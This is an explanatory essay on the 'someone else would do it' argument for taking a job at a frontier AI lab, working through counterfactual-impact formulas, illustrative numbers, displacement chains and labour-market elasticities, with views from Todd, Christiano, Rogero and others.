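# The replacement argument for taking a job at an AI lab

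## The argument and its history

The replacement argument defends taking a job that may do harm on the grounds that refusing would achieve nothing, or would make things worse, because someone as bad or worse would do the work instead. Suppose an engineer has an offer from an AI lab, one of the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. She thinks there is a real chance that what the lab is building will end in catastrophe. She also knows that the lab has many other applicants, and she suspects that most of them aren't worried about this. If she declines, the lab will hire someone else and release its next model on the same day it would have anyway. On this argument, she may as well accept, and perhaps she ought to.

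AI labs train models on vast amounts of data, test them, sell access to them and use the money to train larger ones. Capabilities work mainly makes models more powerful or brings them sooner, such as by planning bigger training runs, improving the algorithms or finding better data. Safety work aims to make models less dangerous, such as by getting them to do what people intend, studying what goes on inside them or guarding them against theft. Many other jobs, in areas like marketing and design, mostly help the company grow. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, classes the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies as speeding up AI.

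The two kinds of work overlap. A model that reliably does what customers ask is safer in one respect and also sells better. Halberstadt (2026) summarizes an ongoing dispute over "prosaic alignment", which roughly means using today's methods to make today's models behave, in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* Its critics say that this research speeds labs up, because a lab has to get a model to behave before it can release it. They also say that it reduces the chance of an alarming failure that might push governments into a pause. Its defenders say that researchers are learning things that may apply to much stronger systems, or that will at least let people use the next generation or two safely.

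Those who think joining does harm start from the labs' goal of building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at almost everything. Nobody yet has a dependable way to control such AI, and every skilled recruit to capabilities work leaves less time to find one. Some people inside the labs share this fear. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. People who agree that the work may be lethal can still disagree about whether to do it, and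 the replacement argument is one possible reason.

### Two versions of the argument

"Someone else would do it" can mean two things. On the weak version, the harm would happen anyway, so taking the job is neutral and the engineer may decide on other grounds, such as the salary or how interesting the work is. On the strong version, a worse person would otherwise hold the post, so taking it does good, and the danger of the work becomes a reason to accept.

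The weak version holds only if the lab would fill the post even if the applicant declined it, and her replacement would do about as much harm in it as she would. The strong version also requires that she care more about safety than the replacement does, and that this affect the results of her work. An engineer who keeps a cluster of chips running overnight, for example, may worry about extinction without that changing how the chips run.

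A long queue of applicants is decent evidence that someone else would take the job, but no evidence about whether that person would be careless. If the lab recruits heavily among people who worry about AI, the next candidate may be as worried as the person deciding. The argument then supports only the weak claim that the lab would find someone, not the strong claim that it would find someone worse. People who use the argument in conversation tend to treat the weak claim as though it established the strong one.

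### The surgeon

Both versions compare a world in which she takes the job with one in which she does not. The usual illustration comes from 80,000 Hours, and Benjamin Todd, one of the charity's founders, restated it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* in July 2015. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has, on a naive count, saved 100 lives, but if she had chosen another career, another surgeon would probably have done the operations. Her *counterfactual* impact is the difference between what happens with her and what would have happened without her. If the other surgeon would have lost five of those patients (the number is only for illustration), that difference is five lives.

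A *marginal* effect is the effect of adding or removing one unit of something when plenty is already there. Surgeons together save an enormous number of people, but the marginal effect of one surgeon is the difference in lives saved when one joins or leaves the profession. *Replaceability*, an essay on Jeff Kaufman's blog, describes a surgeon who performs about two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, or some 4,000 over her career. It then supposes that she tires of the job and retires at 47. Her colleagues work somewhat longer hours while the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so people she would have saved.

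That result depends on the surgeon's colleagues having spare hours and on the hospital finding a replacement. In a town with one surgeon and no applicants for her job, more patients would die if she retired, and her counterfactual impact would be close to the naive count. Likewise, if a lab could not find another engineer like the one it hired, her counterfactual impact would include nearly all the harm she did there.

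### From banking to AI labs

Bernard Williams raised the problem in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who hesitates to take a weapons-research job that would otherwise go to a keener man. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) applied the question to choosing a career. The argument entered practical career advice around 2012, when 80,000 Hours began, and the morally suspect industry at the time was banking.

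*The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours article, considers becoming an investment banker and giving half the income to charity, assuming that banking is pretty bad. It argues that the difference a choice makes matters, not who performs the act, since only a crazy person would push paramedics aside to treat their own injured parents. It then gives both versions of the argument. Top banking jobs are so sought after that someone else would take this one, and that person would very probably care less about ethics. The article supports the second step with a dilemma. If the job leaves a banker some free choices, the more scrupulous banker will make better ones, and if it leaves none, having this particular person in the job does no harm.

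The second half of that dilemma needs more argument. A banker with no discretion may still be better at the job than the next candidate, and in a harmful trade that counts against taking it. The writer considers ability but sets it aside on the grounds that the best candidates hardly differ. The article also relies heavily on the donations. The writer would give away half of a large income, whereas the top fifth of spenders, which would include nearly all bankers, give about 0.4 per cent of what they spend. That is a fair point about money, but it would favour any well-paid job, harmful or not. The writer accepts that some harm remains despite replacement, and holds that only a person with something good to do with the job should take it.

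In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis written the year the charity began, Todd (2012) pointed out a flaw in simply comparing a candidate with a replacement. A replacement who doesn't get the post takes another job and displaces somebody there, who then does the same, forming a displacement chain. A full comparison has to count the effect at each link. Todd still concluded that these effects usually determine which career is ethically better, despite objections based on moral rules and on the bad example a person might set.

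By 2015 Todd thought that people were misusing the idea in two ways, and the article containing the surgeon example was mostly a retreat from it. Some people took harmful jobs and discounted the harm because someone else would have done it. Others passed up work at good charities for the same reason. Both groups had gone from "my impact is less than it looks" to "my impact is roughly nothing", but only the first follows from the argument. Someone whose true impact is half of what it appears to be can still do a lot of harm.

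Todd gave three reasons to think that the true figure is often not small. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, leaving the post unfilled. The person offered the job is the top candidate and will probably do it better than the next one, perhaps by a wide margin, since organisations often say they struggle to hire. And the displaced candidate can work elsewhere, with further effects that are hard to trace.

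He wrote these reasons largely with worthwhile jobs in mind, and for those jobs the first two are encouraging. For a harmful job, the same two count against taking it. If declining leaves a post at a dangerous lab unfilled, less dangerous work gets done. A top candidate who does capabilities work better than the replacement would brings the dangerous model sooner. Only the effect of displacing another candidate remains ambiguous, because it depends on whether that person goes to a rival lab, a safety charity or an accounting software firm.

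Todd also gave moral reasons for caution. Most theories that do not judge acts purely by results forbid harming someone even if that person would come to the same harm anyway, such as by shooting a man a moment before a hitman does. Harmful work can also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to follow. He apologised that the charity had at times presented a "misleadingly simple view", used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, and been slow to correct people who relied on it. He worried most about readers it had discouraged from valuable work, including work at 80,000 Hours itself. He kept the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact, and still thought it lent some weak support to taking a high-paying job in order to donate. He suggested asking the employer what they would do if they could not hire you.

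The argument has since returned in the debate over AI labs, where companies use it as well as job candidates. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company describes its own existence as a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. This is the strong version of the argument, applied to a lab instead of an engineer. Coxon described the same reasoning more critically in his post resigning from Anthropic, which Revkin reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's people believe no one else will act responsibly and so think they must do it themselves. He asked researchers at the labs whether they should really keep their heads down because "it's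 happening anyway".

A person can, however, accept the argument for the company's bet without accepting it for the candidate's decision, or the reverse. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, explained his reasoning at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). He gives a double-digit probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future, and says that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds in a footnote that some justifications of this form are bad, such as wanting to be part of the action. But he took the job mainly because he thought he could help design the character of the company's models. He also thinks it can be right to work on safety even at a lab that does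 more harm than good.

By the autumn of 2026 the dispute was over whether worried staff should leave. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the label SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for a position he opposes. His definition includes the claim that employees who take the danger seriously should quit, whatever their role and whether or not their company is better than its rivals. Mowshowitz, who writes widely on AI, quotes this definition while attacking him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), and replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander wants staff to organise instead. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) he calls good AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable", so he expects a lab to negotiate if a dozen of its best threaten to walk out. Being that hard to replace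 would give them leverage if they stay, but it is a problem for the weak version, because it means their leaving, or never joining, would also hurt the lab. Alexander has star researchers in mind, though, and ordinary engineers may be easier to replace.

Halberstadt, a software engineer, takes the opposite view of the labour market in a post from the same month, which states the strong version of the argument plainly. He writes that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a candidate who refuses a safety job will not slow anyone down. The job will go to someone just as able who does not care about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and who will work on whatever helps release the current model. In a footnote he asks whether this reasoning would equally justify capabilities work, and admits that he has no clear-cut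 answer. He treats the two differently because he thinks capabilities work is obviously bad, while safety work is a borderline case. This reply depends on a judgement about the work itself, which the replacement argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

A commenter on the post, RationalElf, objected, much as Todd had, that safety jobs at the top labs sometimes stay empty or go to noticeably weaker people. The commenter also argued that if someone equally good would do the job, the safety-minded candidate is free to take a job that only someone who cares about the risk should fill, such as one at METR, which independently evaluates AI models. Halberstadt answered that he was addressing people whose alternative is an ordinary programming job, not safety work elsewhere. That restriction makes the advice much more plausible but means it applies to far fewer people.

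What the engineer should conclude depends first on how to calculate the difference one hire makes, since partial replacement, skill and concern can have opposing effects. It also depends on whether the lab would fill her post if she turned it down, how labs choose whom to hire, who her replacement would be, how much less that person would care, and where they would go if she took the post. She needs some idea of what worried employees manage to change from inside, and of what happened at the labs when such employees left. Other engineers are making the same calculation, and if every worried engineer reaches the same answer, the labs may fill up with people who each thought their own arrival made no difference. Even if all these answers favoured the argument, she would still have to ask whether "someone else would do it" excuses a person who does harm, and whether people who say it are reasoning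 or just looking for permission.

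## Calculating the difference one hire makes

The surgeon example compares one person with one replacement, and MacAskill does the same with Sophie, a doctor working for a charity in a poor country. She saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. MacAskill adds in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex, but he omits the complications because his philosophical point doesn't need them.

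The subtraction leaves out details that someone deciding about a real job needs. It assumes that the charity would certainly have found another doctor, that Sophie would have done nothing useful elsewhere, and that the other doctor does nothing useful after losing the post to her. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) credits MacAskill with distinguishing "simplistic" replaceability, which is roughly this subtraction, from "correct" replaceability, which includes every other job the decision affects.

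### The formula

Let v be the value of what a person does in the job, and w the value of what the same person does otherwise, with harm counted as negative value. The subscript y (for "you") marks the person deciding, here the engineer, and r marks the replacement. The refill rate, q, is the expected number of other people employed because she declines. It is 0 if the job would stay unfilled and 1 if the lab would fully replace her.

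If she accepts, her work at the lab is worth v_y. The replacement, whom the lab would have hired with probability q, works somewhere else, which contributes q × w_r. If she declines, her outside work is worth w_y, and the replacement's work at the lab contributes q × v_r. Subtracting the second total from the first gives:

**effect of accepting = (v_y − w_y) − q(v_r − w_r)**

The first bracket is the value of moving the engineer from her outside work into the lab. The second is the value of the same move for the replacement. It is subtracted because her accepting the job prevents that move, and multiplied by q because the move might not have happened even if she had declined.

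The formula can also be read as a gamble. With probability 1 − q the lab gains an extra worker, and with probability q it gets her instead of somebody else. If she and the replacement are identical, the second outcome changes nothing, and the formula reduces to (1 − q)(v − w). If the job does more harm than the alternative, this value is negative unless the lab is certain to refill the post, in which case it is zero. This is the weak version of the argument, and the strong version also requires the two people to differ.

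The v terms have to include every effect of holding the post, such as the models the engineer speeds up, the tests she insists on, what she learns, whom she persuades and how much of her salary she gives away. These effects vary a great deal between posts at the same lab. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data speeds up dangerous AI the most, and that adapting a finished model or building products on it does so less, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

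### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the engineer would do 1.0 units of harm by making the lab's models more powerful, and 0.4 units of good by pressing for safety measures. Then v_y is −0.6. The replacement would be just as good at the technical work and do the same harm, but would do only 0.1 units of good on safety, so v_r is −0.9. Outside the lab, each of them would do work that is neither good nor bad, so w_y and w_r are both 0.

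The effect of accepting is then −0.6 + 0.9q. If the lab would certainly hire someone else (q = 1), accepting does 0.3 units of good, which is her full advantage on safety. If the post would stay empty (q = 0), accepting does 0.6 units of harm. Accepting does more good than harm only if q is above 0.6 divided by 0.9, or about 0.67.

If both outside options are worth nothing, the break-even point depends only on the ratio of the two harms. The engineer doesn't need to know whether a unit of harm means a minute less to prepare for superintelligence or a year less. If she would do two-thirds of the harm the replacement would, taking the job reduces expected harm only if the refill rate is above two-thirds. If she would do nine-tenths of it, which seems more realistic for many engineering jobs, the rate has to be above nine-tenths.

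*Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same idea as a factor, a person's actual effect divided by the effect they appear to have in the job. Someone who appears to save 100 lives but makes a difference of ten has a factor of 10 per cent. This works well for good jobs but can mislead people about harmful ones, because a factor between 0 and 1 makes a harm smaller but can't turn it into a benefit. Someone who is 90 per cent replaceable in a job that does 0.6 units of harm still does 0.06 units. Taking the job is beneficial only if the factor is negative, which requires a replacement who would be worse or who has something better to do elsewhere, not just a long queue of identical applicants.

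### What else she could do

If the engineer could do outside work worth 0.3 and everything else stayed the same, the effect of accepting the job would be −0.9 + 0.9q. Accepting would then do net harm unless q = 1, where it would break even. At a refill rate of 0.9, the effect would change from 0.21 units of good to 0.09 units of harm.

The 0.3 has to be a net figure, because she would displace people outside the lab too. Say she could do work worth 0.6 at an independent group that tests AI models. If that group has a refill rate of 0.5, and the person it would otherwise have hired is equally good and has nothing else useful to do, her joining adds only 0.3. People who compare a lab job with a worthy alternative often discount only one of them for replaceability, depending on which job they want.

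80,000 Hours says there are many more promising openings outside the labs than there used to be, at government institutes, nonprofit research organisations and academic groups. It also says that work outside is sometimes less effective, because the labs control the most advanced models and have more computing power and information. For an engineer whose realistic alternative is an accounting software firm, w_y may well be close to zero, but it could be large for an experienced safety researcher, who might do more good by declining even a fairly useful lab job.

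Carlsmith, whose reasons for joining Anthropic appeared above, is a case of the second kind. He was unsure that joining was the right decision, and wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he might do more valuable work elsewhere. He did not publish his reasoning on that point, but he listed what he expected to learn about how labs develop AI in practice, and described the job as promising enough to be worth trying. These considerations belong in v_y as well. A job that turns out badly does less harm if the person is prepared to leave it, and he said he would arrange his finances so that he could.

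### Where the displaced candidate goes

The remaining term, w_r, is the value of what the replacement does after failing to get the post. It depends on the displacement chain from Todd's 2012 thesis. He called the plain subtraction the Simple Analysis, the chain that undermines it the Iteration Effect, and the full count over every link in the chain the Sophisticated Analysis.

In Sophie's case, counting the rest of the chain can restore most of the impact that the subtraction removed. Suppose the doctor she displaces goes to a second clinic that would otherwise have had no doctor, and saves eight lives a week there. Sophie's joining then saves nine more lives a week (ten, minus nine, plus eight) instead of one. Koehler and colleagues describe the two possibilities as balancing out. Either nobody else would have done the job, and the person who takes it gets full credit, or somebody else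 would have, and that person is now free to do other good work.

For a harmful job, the same reasoning weakens the case for accepting. Suppose the displaced engineer in the main example joins a rival lab, where he also does 0.9 units of harm. If the rival's refill rate is 0.5, then half the time someone just like him would have done that harm in the same post, and this third person does something harmless instead. That gives w_r = −0.9 + (0.5 × 0.9) = −0.45. The effect of accepting is now −0.6 + 0.45q, which is harmful at every q. Even if the first lab were certain to fill the post, accepting would do 0.15 units of harm.

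| Refill rate (q) | Main example | She has outside work worth 0.3 | Displaced candidate joins a rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | +0.12 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| 1 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |

Accepting can be harmful even if he is not certain to join a rival. If his only alternative to joining the rival is harmless work, then at a refill rate of 0.8, a chance of more than one in three that he joins the rival is enough to make accepting harmful. At a refill rate of 1, a chance of more than two in three is enough.

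The chain may also continue past the second lab. Suppose that everyone who loses a post at one lab finds one at another, and that each lab sometimes makes room for an extra person instead of turning somebody away. Eventually one lab makes room, and the chain stops with one more person working in the industry than before. On these numbers w_r is −0.9, and accepting does the full 0.6 units of harm, just as if the first post would otherwise have stayed empty.

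If the labs instead have a fixed number of posts between them, accepting one leaves someone else without a lab job. That person is likely to be the weakest engineer who would otherwise have had one, and may be much less able than the runner-up for the original post. Baseball statisticians similarly compare a player with a substitute the club could easily call up, not with its next-best player. If the weakest engineer would have done 0.5 units of harm, and everyone who changes posts does as much harm in the new one as in the old one, accepting adds 0.1 units of harm, even though the labs fill every post. Comparing the new hire only with the runner-up would have shown a benefit of 0.3 units.

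If the displaced candidate does something good instead, such as working for a safety charity, w_r is positive, which favours accepting. But Todd points out in the same interview that this benefit doesn't arise when the other candidate doesn't care about doing good. In the strong version of the argument, the replacement is careless about safety, and careless people rarely go on to work for safety charities. Someone using the argument therefore can't easily claim that taking the post both keeps out a careless engineer and frees a conscientious one for better things.

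One respectable argument, however, uses only the second claim. Suppose the replacement is as worried as the engineer, so that both would do 0.6 units of harm in the post, but the replacement could do outside work worth 0.3 and she could not. The effect of accepting is −0.6 + 0.9q, as in the main example, so she again needs a refill rate above 0.67. Her reason for accepting is now that she would give up less outside work than the replacement would.

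### Christiano's answer to the chain

Nobody can follow a real displacement chain very far. In January 2013, Paul Christiano, now well known for his AI safety research, tried to get around this problem with a series of positions, each of which he hoped was less naive than the last.

Christiano starts with a person who looks only at the direct consequences of a job. The person then notices that someone else would otherwise do it, so they ignore those consequences and think only about the salary, which a replacement would spend differently. A small correction is to count anything else the two would do differently, including how well they do the work. Christiano's example is a person who intends to sabotage the company, when the replacement probably doesn't.

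When one more person is willing to do a job, pay falls very slightly and slightly more of the work gets done. How much more depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. Christiano argues that in most industries workers readily move elsewhere when pay falls, so the total amount of work hardly changes and the person is back to considering the salary.

Christiano then considers what happens to the displaced worker, who takes a second job and pushes someone else into a third. Each step has a small effect on pay, but the sum is unpredictable. Instead of tracing these effects, he assumes that the market uses labour roughly efficiently both before and after the newcomer arrives. If so, it makes no difference which job the newcomer takes. The economy gains one worker, whose labour ends up wherever it is most productive at the margin, or, since governments and philanthropists also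 pay for work, wherever it is best rewarded.

If AI labs would reward one more good engineer better than any other employer would, the engineer could join the accounting software firm and still send someone to a lab. Whoever would have had her job there would take one elsewhere, displacing another engineer, and so on until one joined a lab. Accepting the lab job would then do no more harm than declining it.

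Christiano then considers how workers differ. They have different skills, but he thinks this often matters less than it seems. If the engineer can do either of two jobs, other people probably can too, and any who were undecided between the two will switch and cancel out her choice. His conclusion comes from workers' different values. If everyone chose work only for the pay, the jobs that got done would be those that produced the most economic value, whereas if everyone chose only by how much good the work did, they would be those that directly did the most good. The real labour force is somewhere in between. A person who gives some weight to moral reasons slightly shifts its mix of values, and so slightly changes which jobs get done.

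This means the engineer's refusal has an effect even if she never learns who took the post. It makes the pool of engineers a little more reluctant to do this kind of work for a given salary, so the labs have to pay slightly more or do slightly less. Christiano's approach works without identifying the replacement or following anyone from job to job, which is a great advantage over adding up links.

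This market reasoning concerns how much of each kind of work gets done, but the strong version is largely about what a particular person does once inside, such as refusing to sign off a test that a colleague would have approved. Christiano's early correction for the differences between a person and their substitute covers this, but his later steps don't develop it. His conclusion also assumes that workers care enough about money for markets to work well. He says it fails for people whose values are so unusual that they take jobs nobody else would consider, unless they can make explicit trades with others. He presented the whole argument tentatively, saying he didn't know whether the later steps were reasonable and hoping that someone who understood economics better would take them up.

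### Rogero's objection

Joe Rogero says he always answers no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier lab. In 2025 he responded to the strong version of the argument, which he calls "better me than the alternative". His wording includes the claim that taking the job is the most good the person can reasonably expect to do.

Rogero thinks that this rests on three assumptions:

1. The candidate won't do the job better than another engineer, and so won't make AI more capable than it would have been.
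2. The candidate's work will make a meaningful difference to safety.
3. Policy is hopeless, and the candidate has no better way to help outside the lab.

He accepts that the first may be true, but wouldn't want a job where humanity's future could depend on his not being too good at it. On the second, he asks how the candidate expects to improve safety. He says that safety research at the labs is under pressure to serve the next product, that chances to blow the whistle are rare, and that earlier attempts to steer labs from inside haven't gone well. He calls the third "an unforced error", because many policymakers are privately worried, the American public largely supports regulation, and a crisis can bring rapid change.

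In the formula's terms, Rogero's first assumption is that the skill gap, or how much better the engineer does the job than the replacement would, is zero. His second is that the concern gap, or how much more she would do for safety in the post, is large. His third is that w_y is small. He doesn't address the other two terms here, which cover whether the lab would fill the post and what the displaced candidate would do next, although a low refill rate or the candidate's move to a rival lab would strengthen his case.

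The argument doesn't need all three assumptions, because it still works with a skill gap if the concern gap is bigger. Suppose the engineer is 20 per cent better than the replacement at making models more powerful, so that she does 1.2 units of harm, and still adds 0.4 for safety. Then v_y is −0.8. With certain replacement, accepting still does 0.1 units of good, but the refill rate she needs rises from 0.67 to 0.89. If she were more than 30 per cent better, accepting would do harm even at a refill rate of 1, so Rogero is right to worry about the skill gap.

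The second assumption is much harder to drop. If the engineer would add no more for safety than the replacement, taking the job can do good only if she is worse at the harmful part of it, the replacement would do more good elsewhere, or something outside the work makes up the difference, such as giving away much of her salary. Any of these could be true, but they aren't what people usually mean by "better me than the alternative".

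The third assumption is stronger than the argument requires. A person can think that AI policy is promising and still have no prospect of a job in it. The calculation depends on what this engineer would do if she declined. In the main example, at q = 1, accepting does good as long as her outside work is worth less than 0.3. Someone who could get policy work and do it well should be persuaded by Rogero's points about policymakers and public opinion. Those points are weaker reasons for someone who would otherwise write accounting software, unless that person could retrain.

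Most of the argument in the replies to Rogero was about the size of the second term. One reader thought that if the labs had even a 20 per cent chance of making superintelligence safe, a single person who raised it to 20.01 per cent would have achieved something extraordinary. Another asked what would be lost in gaining that extra hundredth of a percentage point. Suppose that researchers outside the labs would, with enough time, have an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem, that success by either group is enough, and that their chances are independent. The new hire's contribution then matters only in the 20 per cent of cases where the outsiders fail, so it raises the overall chance of success by 0.002 percentage points. If her work also speeds the labs up, the outsiders have less time. Lowering their chance by 0.0025 points would cancel her contribution, because they are needed in the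 80 per cent of cases where the labs fail, and any larger reduction would make her effect a net loss.

The first reader replied that if a lab really can solve the problem, the good done by one more person working on it there will clearly outweigh the harm from the speedup. That could well be true. But the two of them started from very different beliefs about whether labs can make superintelligence safe at all, and the first reader thought they were arguing more about this than about careers.

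### Which terms anyone can measure

The engineer knows most about w_y. She can apply for other jobs, see which offers she gets, and ask people in those jobs what they achieve. She can also ask the lab about q. Economists have methods for studying it, but 80,000 Hours found that they have reliable figures for very few individual industries. Todd's rough estimates for an ordinary labour market, in a comment on a blog post by Ben Kuhn, imply a refill rate between 0.2 and 0.8. In the 2020 interview he guessed 0.5 on average. In the main example, accepting causes a harm of 0.42 at a refill rate of 0.2, a harm of 0.15 at 0.5, and a benefit of 0.12 at 0.8. If no one can estimate the rate more precisely, she can't tell whether accepting would do harm or good.

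Counting people also misses some of the work, because employers can change the hours of existing staff as well as the number they hire, as the same 80,000 Hours article points out. If colleagues cover an empty post by working late, the lab loses less work than a refill rate of 0 suggests, and some of the harm happens anyway.

A manager who has seen both candidates' test results may have a fair idea of the skill gap between them. A difference in concern is harder to observe, and its effect on the lab is harder still to estimate. Nobody can measure the harm directly, and it is debatable whether the work is harmful overall. 80,000 Hours notes that slowing AI research now might make later progress faster and more dangerous, because computing power would keep growing and researchers could then use it all at once. Someone who found that convincing could think that some capabilities work does good,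 and would not need the replacement argument to justify doing it.

Todd concludes in the interview that replaceability is a fairly small correction, perhaps halving a person's effect, and that people choosing careers face much bigger uncertainties. That is sensible advice for choosing between two good jobs, because half of a large benefit is still a benefit. It is less reassuring for a harmful job, where the net effect is a small difference between two larger harms and a modest error in estimating either one can reverse it. In the main example with a refill rate of 0.8, changing the replacement's harm from 0.9 to 0.7 turns a benefit of 0.12 into a harm of 0.04.

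The term w_r has the least evidence behind it. The lab may know who came second, but the engineer usually doesn't, and neither can trace the people further down the chain. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* concludes that the argument usually either fails or is impossible to assess, because employees lack salary data, firms struggle to judge applicants, and the details of a case matter far more than general reasoning about labour markets.

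Christiano agreed in the comments that many, perhaps most, appeals to replaceability had made people's analysis worse. But he said ignorance did not justify assuming that each person who takes a job adds one more person doing it, which would mean setting q at 0. Without clear evidence about a particular employer, he would start with the ordinary economic estimate, based on how workers and firms respond to pay, and depart from it only for a good reason.

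## Whether the post would be filled anyway

Christiano would start from the ordinary economic estimate, which needs only two numbers. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a kind of work grows when pay rises by one per cent. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of people employers want to hire falls after the same rise. Economists usually write e_d as a negative number, but only its size matters here.

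### The standard estimate

Suppose 10,000 engineers of about equal ability work in an industry with many employers, and that e_s is 3 and e_d is 1. One more engineer now wants to work there. At current pay there is one more person than there are posts, so pay falls until there is room for her. A fall of one per cent would lead 300 engineers to leave for other work and employers to create 100 posts, making room for 400 people. Making room for one person takes a four-hundredth of that fall, or about $5 a year on a salary of $200,000. Three-quarters of the room comes from other engineers leaving and one-quarter from new posts. If she stays away, pay is $5 higher and, on average, 0.75 of another engineer works there instead, so the refill rate is 0.75.

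The same steps work for any numbers. If N people work in the industry and pay falls by a fraction p, then e_s × N × p people leave and employers create e_d × N × p posts. Together these must make room for one person, so N × p = 1/(e_s + e_d). The newcomer raises employment by e_d/(e_s + e_d), and the rest of the room comes from people she displaces:

**q = e_s/(e_s + e_d)**

q does not depend on the size of the industry or the level of pay. If workers are reluctant to leave and employers are quick to expand (for example, e_s = 0.5 and e_d = 2), q is 0.2, and an engineer who declines a job reduces the industry's workforce by four-fifths of a worker. For q to exceed the break-even rate of about 0.67 in the previous section's main example, supply must be more than twice as elastic as demand.

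80,000 Hours treats the fraction of a job that an applicant adds as a probability. If one more applicant lowers pay from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is an even chance that this leads some employer to hire a person it would otherwise have turned away, the applicant adds half a job on average. Most single decisions change nothing, because firms tolerate small departures from their best plan and don't reopen a budget over $5. But an applicant can't know whether hers is the application that leads a firm to hire more, so if a thousand extra workers would have an effect, she should count a thousandth of it.

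The elasticities themselves are a bigger problem. In one of the few cases where economists have measured supply to individual employers, that of nurses and hospitals, 80,000 Hours cites one study that puts the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8 and a later one that puts it at 0.1. If a hospital's elasticity of demand were 1, these figures would imply a q anywhere from 0.09 to 0.79. Nobody has better numbers for machine-learning engineers, so the article reasons from the character of each industry instead:

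| Kind of labour market | Examples | Extra jobs per newcomer | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences or training places limit numbers | Medical school, barristers in the UK | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |
| Skills transfer easily to other industries | Banking, consultancy | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Long training, and staff committed to the work | Qualified doctors in the UK | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
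| Workers strongly prefer this industry | Charities | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Very specialised posts | GiveWell, which evaluates charities | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

These are an economist's informed guesses, and jobs at a single AI lab could belong in several rows. The value of q depends on the other workers' attachment to the industry, not on that of the person taking the job. Engineers who keep servers running have skills that banks and retailers also want, which suggests a q above 0.5. Researchers who are determined to work with the most advanced models won't leave over a small pay cut, which suggests a lower q.

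The elasticity of demand is just as hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours expects demand to be fairly inelastic where human skill is the main thing a firm buys, because the firm can't easily substitute something else. That would raise q. But a lab that can give part of an engineer's work to its own models does have a substitute, so its demand may be more elastic than this reasoning suggests. If so, more posts would stay empty when people declined them, but the models would still do some of the work.

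### Quotas, hiring bars and powerful employers

The formula assumes that pay adjusts until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one and every employer has the staff it wants. If something prevents this, q can be close to either end of its range.

A fixed quota pushes the probability that the post would be filled anyway towards 1. If a medical school has 200 places and 2,000 suitable applicants, one person's withdrawal still leaves 200 students in the class. Pay above the level needed to fill the posts has the same effect, whether it results from a union, a minimum wage or the employer's wish to keep staff loyal, because there is always a queue of applicants and adding one more doesn't change how many are hired. A lab team with approval to hire exactly four people this year works in much the same way, provided there is a fifth applicant it would accept.

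Quotas often apply only to entry. 80,000 Hours notes that a student who gives up a medical school place doesn't change the number of doctors, while a qualified doctor who leaves medicine probably does, because hospitals must compete for a limited number of trained people. If a lab runs a training scheme with a fixed number of places, turning one down may not harm the lab at all, even though the same person's resignation three years later would harm it considerably.

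Threshold hiring pushes q towards 0. A firm that hires this way takes everyone who meets a set standard, so when a qualified person declines, the firm ends up smaller. Kuhn's example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he says was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. An economist might expect such a firm to raise pay or spend more on recruiting until it had all the people it wanted. Kuhn replies that skilled technical workers may be so scarce that higher pay would attract few more, and that firms with high profit margins can get by without being run perfectly. In any case, he says, career decisions should rest on what firms do, even if it is irrational. He thinks threshold hiring is common in software and finance, though he admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

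Christiano challenged this in the comments under Kuhn's post by asking how the threshold got set. A profitable firm hires anyone who will bring in more than they cost. How much a trader brings in depends on how many others, mostly at other firms, are chasing the same opportunities. As people enter finance, each additional trader brings in less, so every firm's threshold gradually rises, and it falls as people leave. To a manager inside the firm, ordinary supply and demand would look like a fixed threshold with no quota. Christiano would expect a similar result even with a single employer that strictly followed its threshold, because each hire affects where it sets the threshold later.

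On this view, if the engineer declines, nobody fills the post that month. But the lab then has slightly fewer staff than it planned, so at some later review it lowers its hiring bar a little. Her replacement is someone who would have narrowly missed the old bar, hired perhaps a year later.

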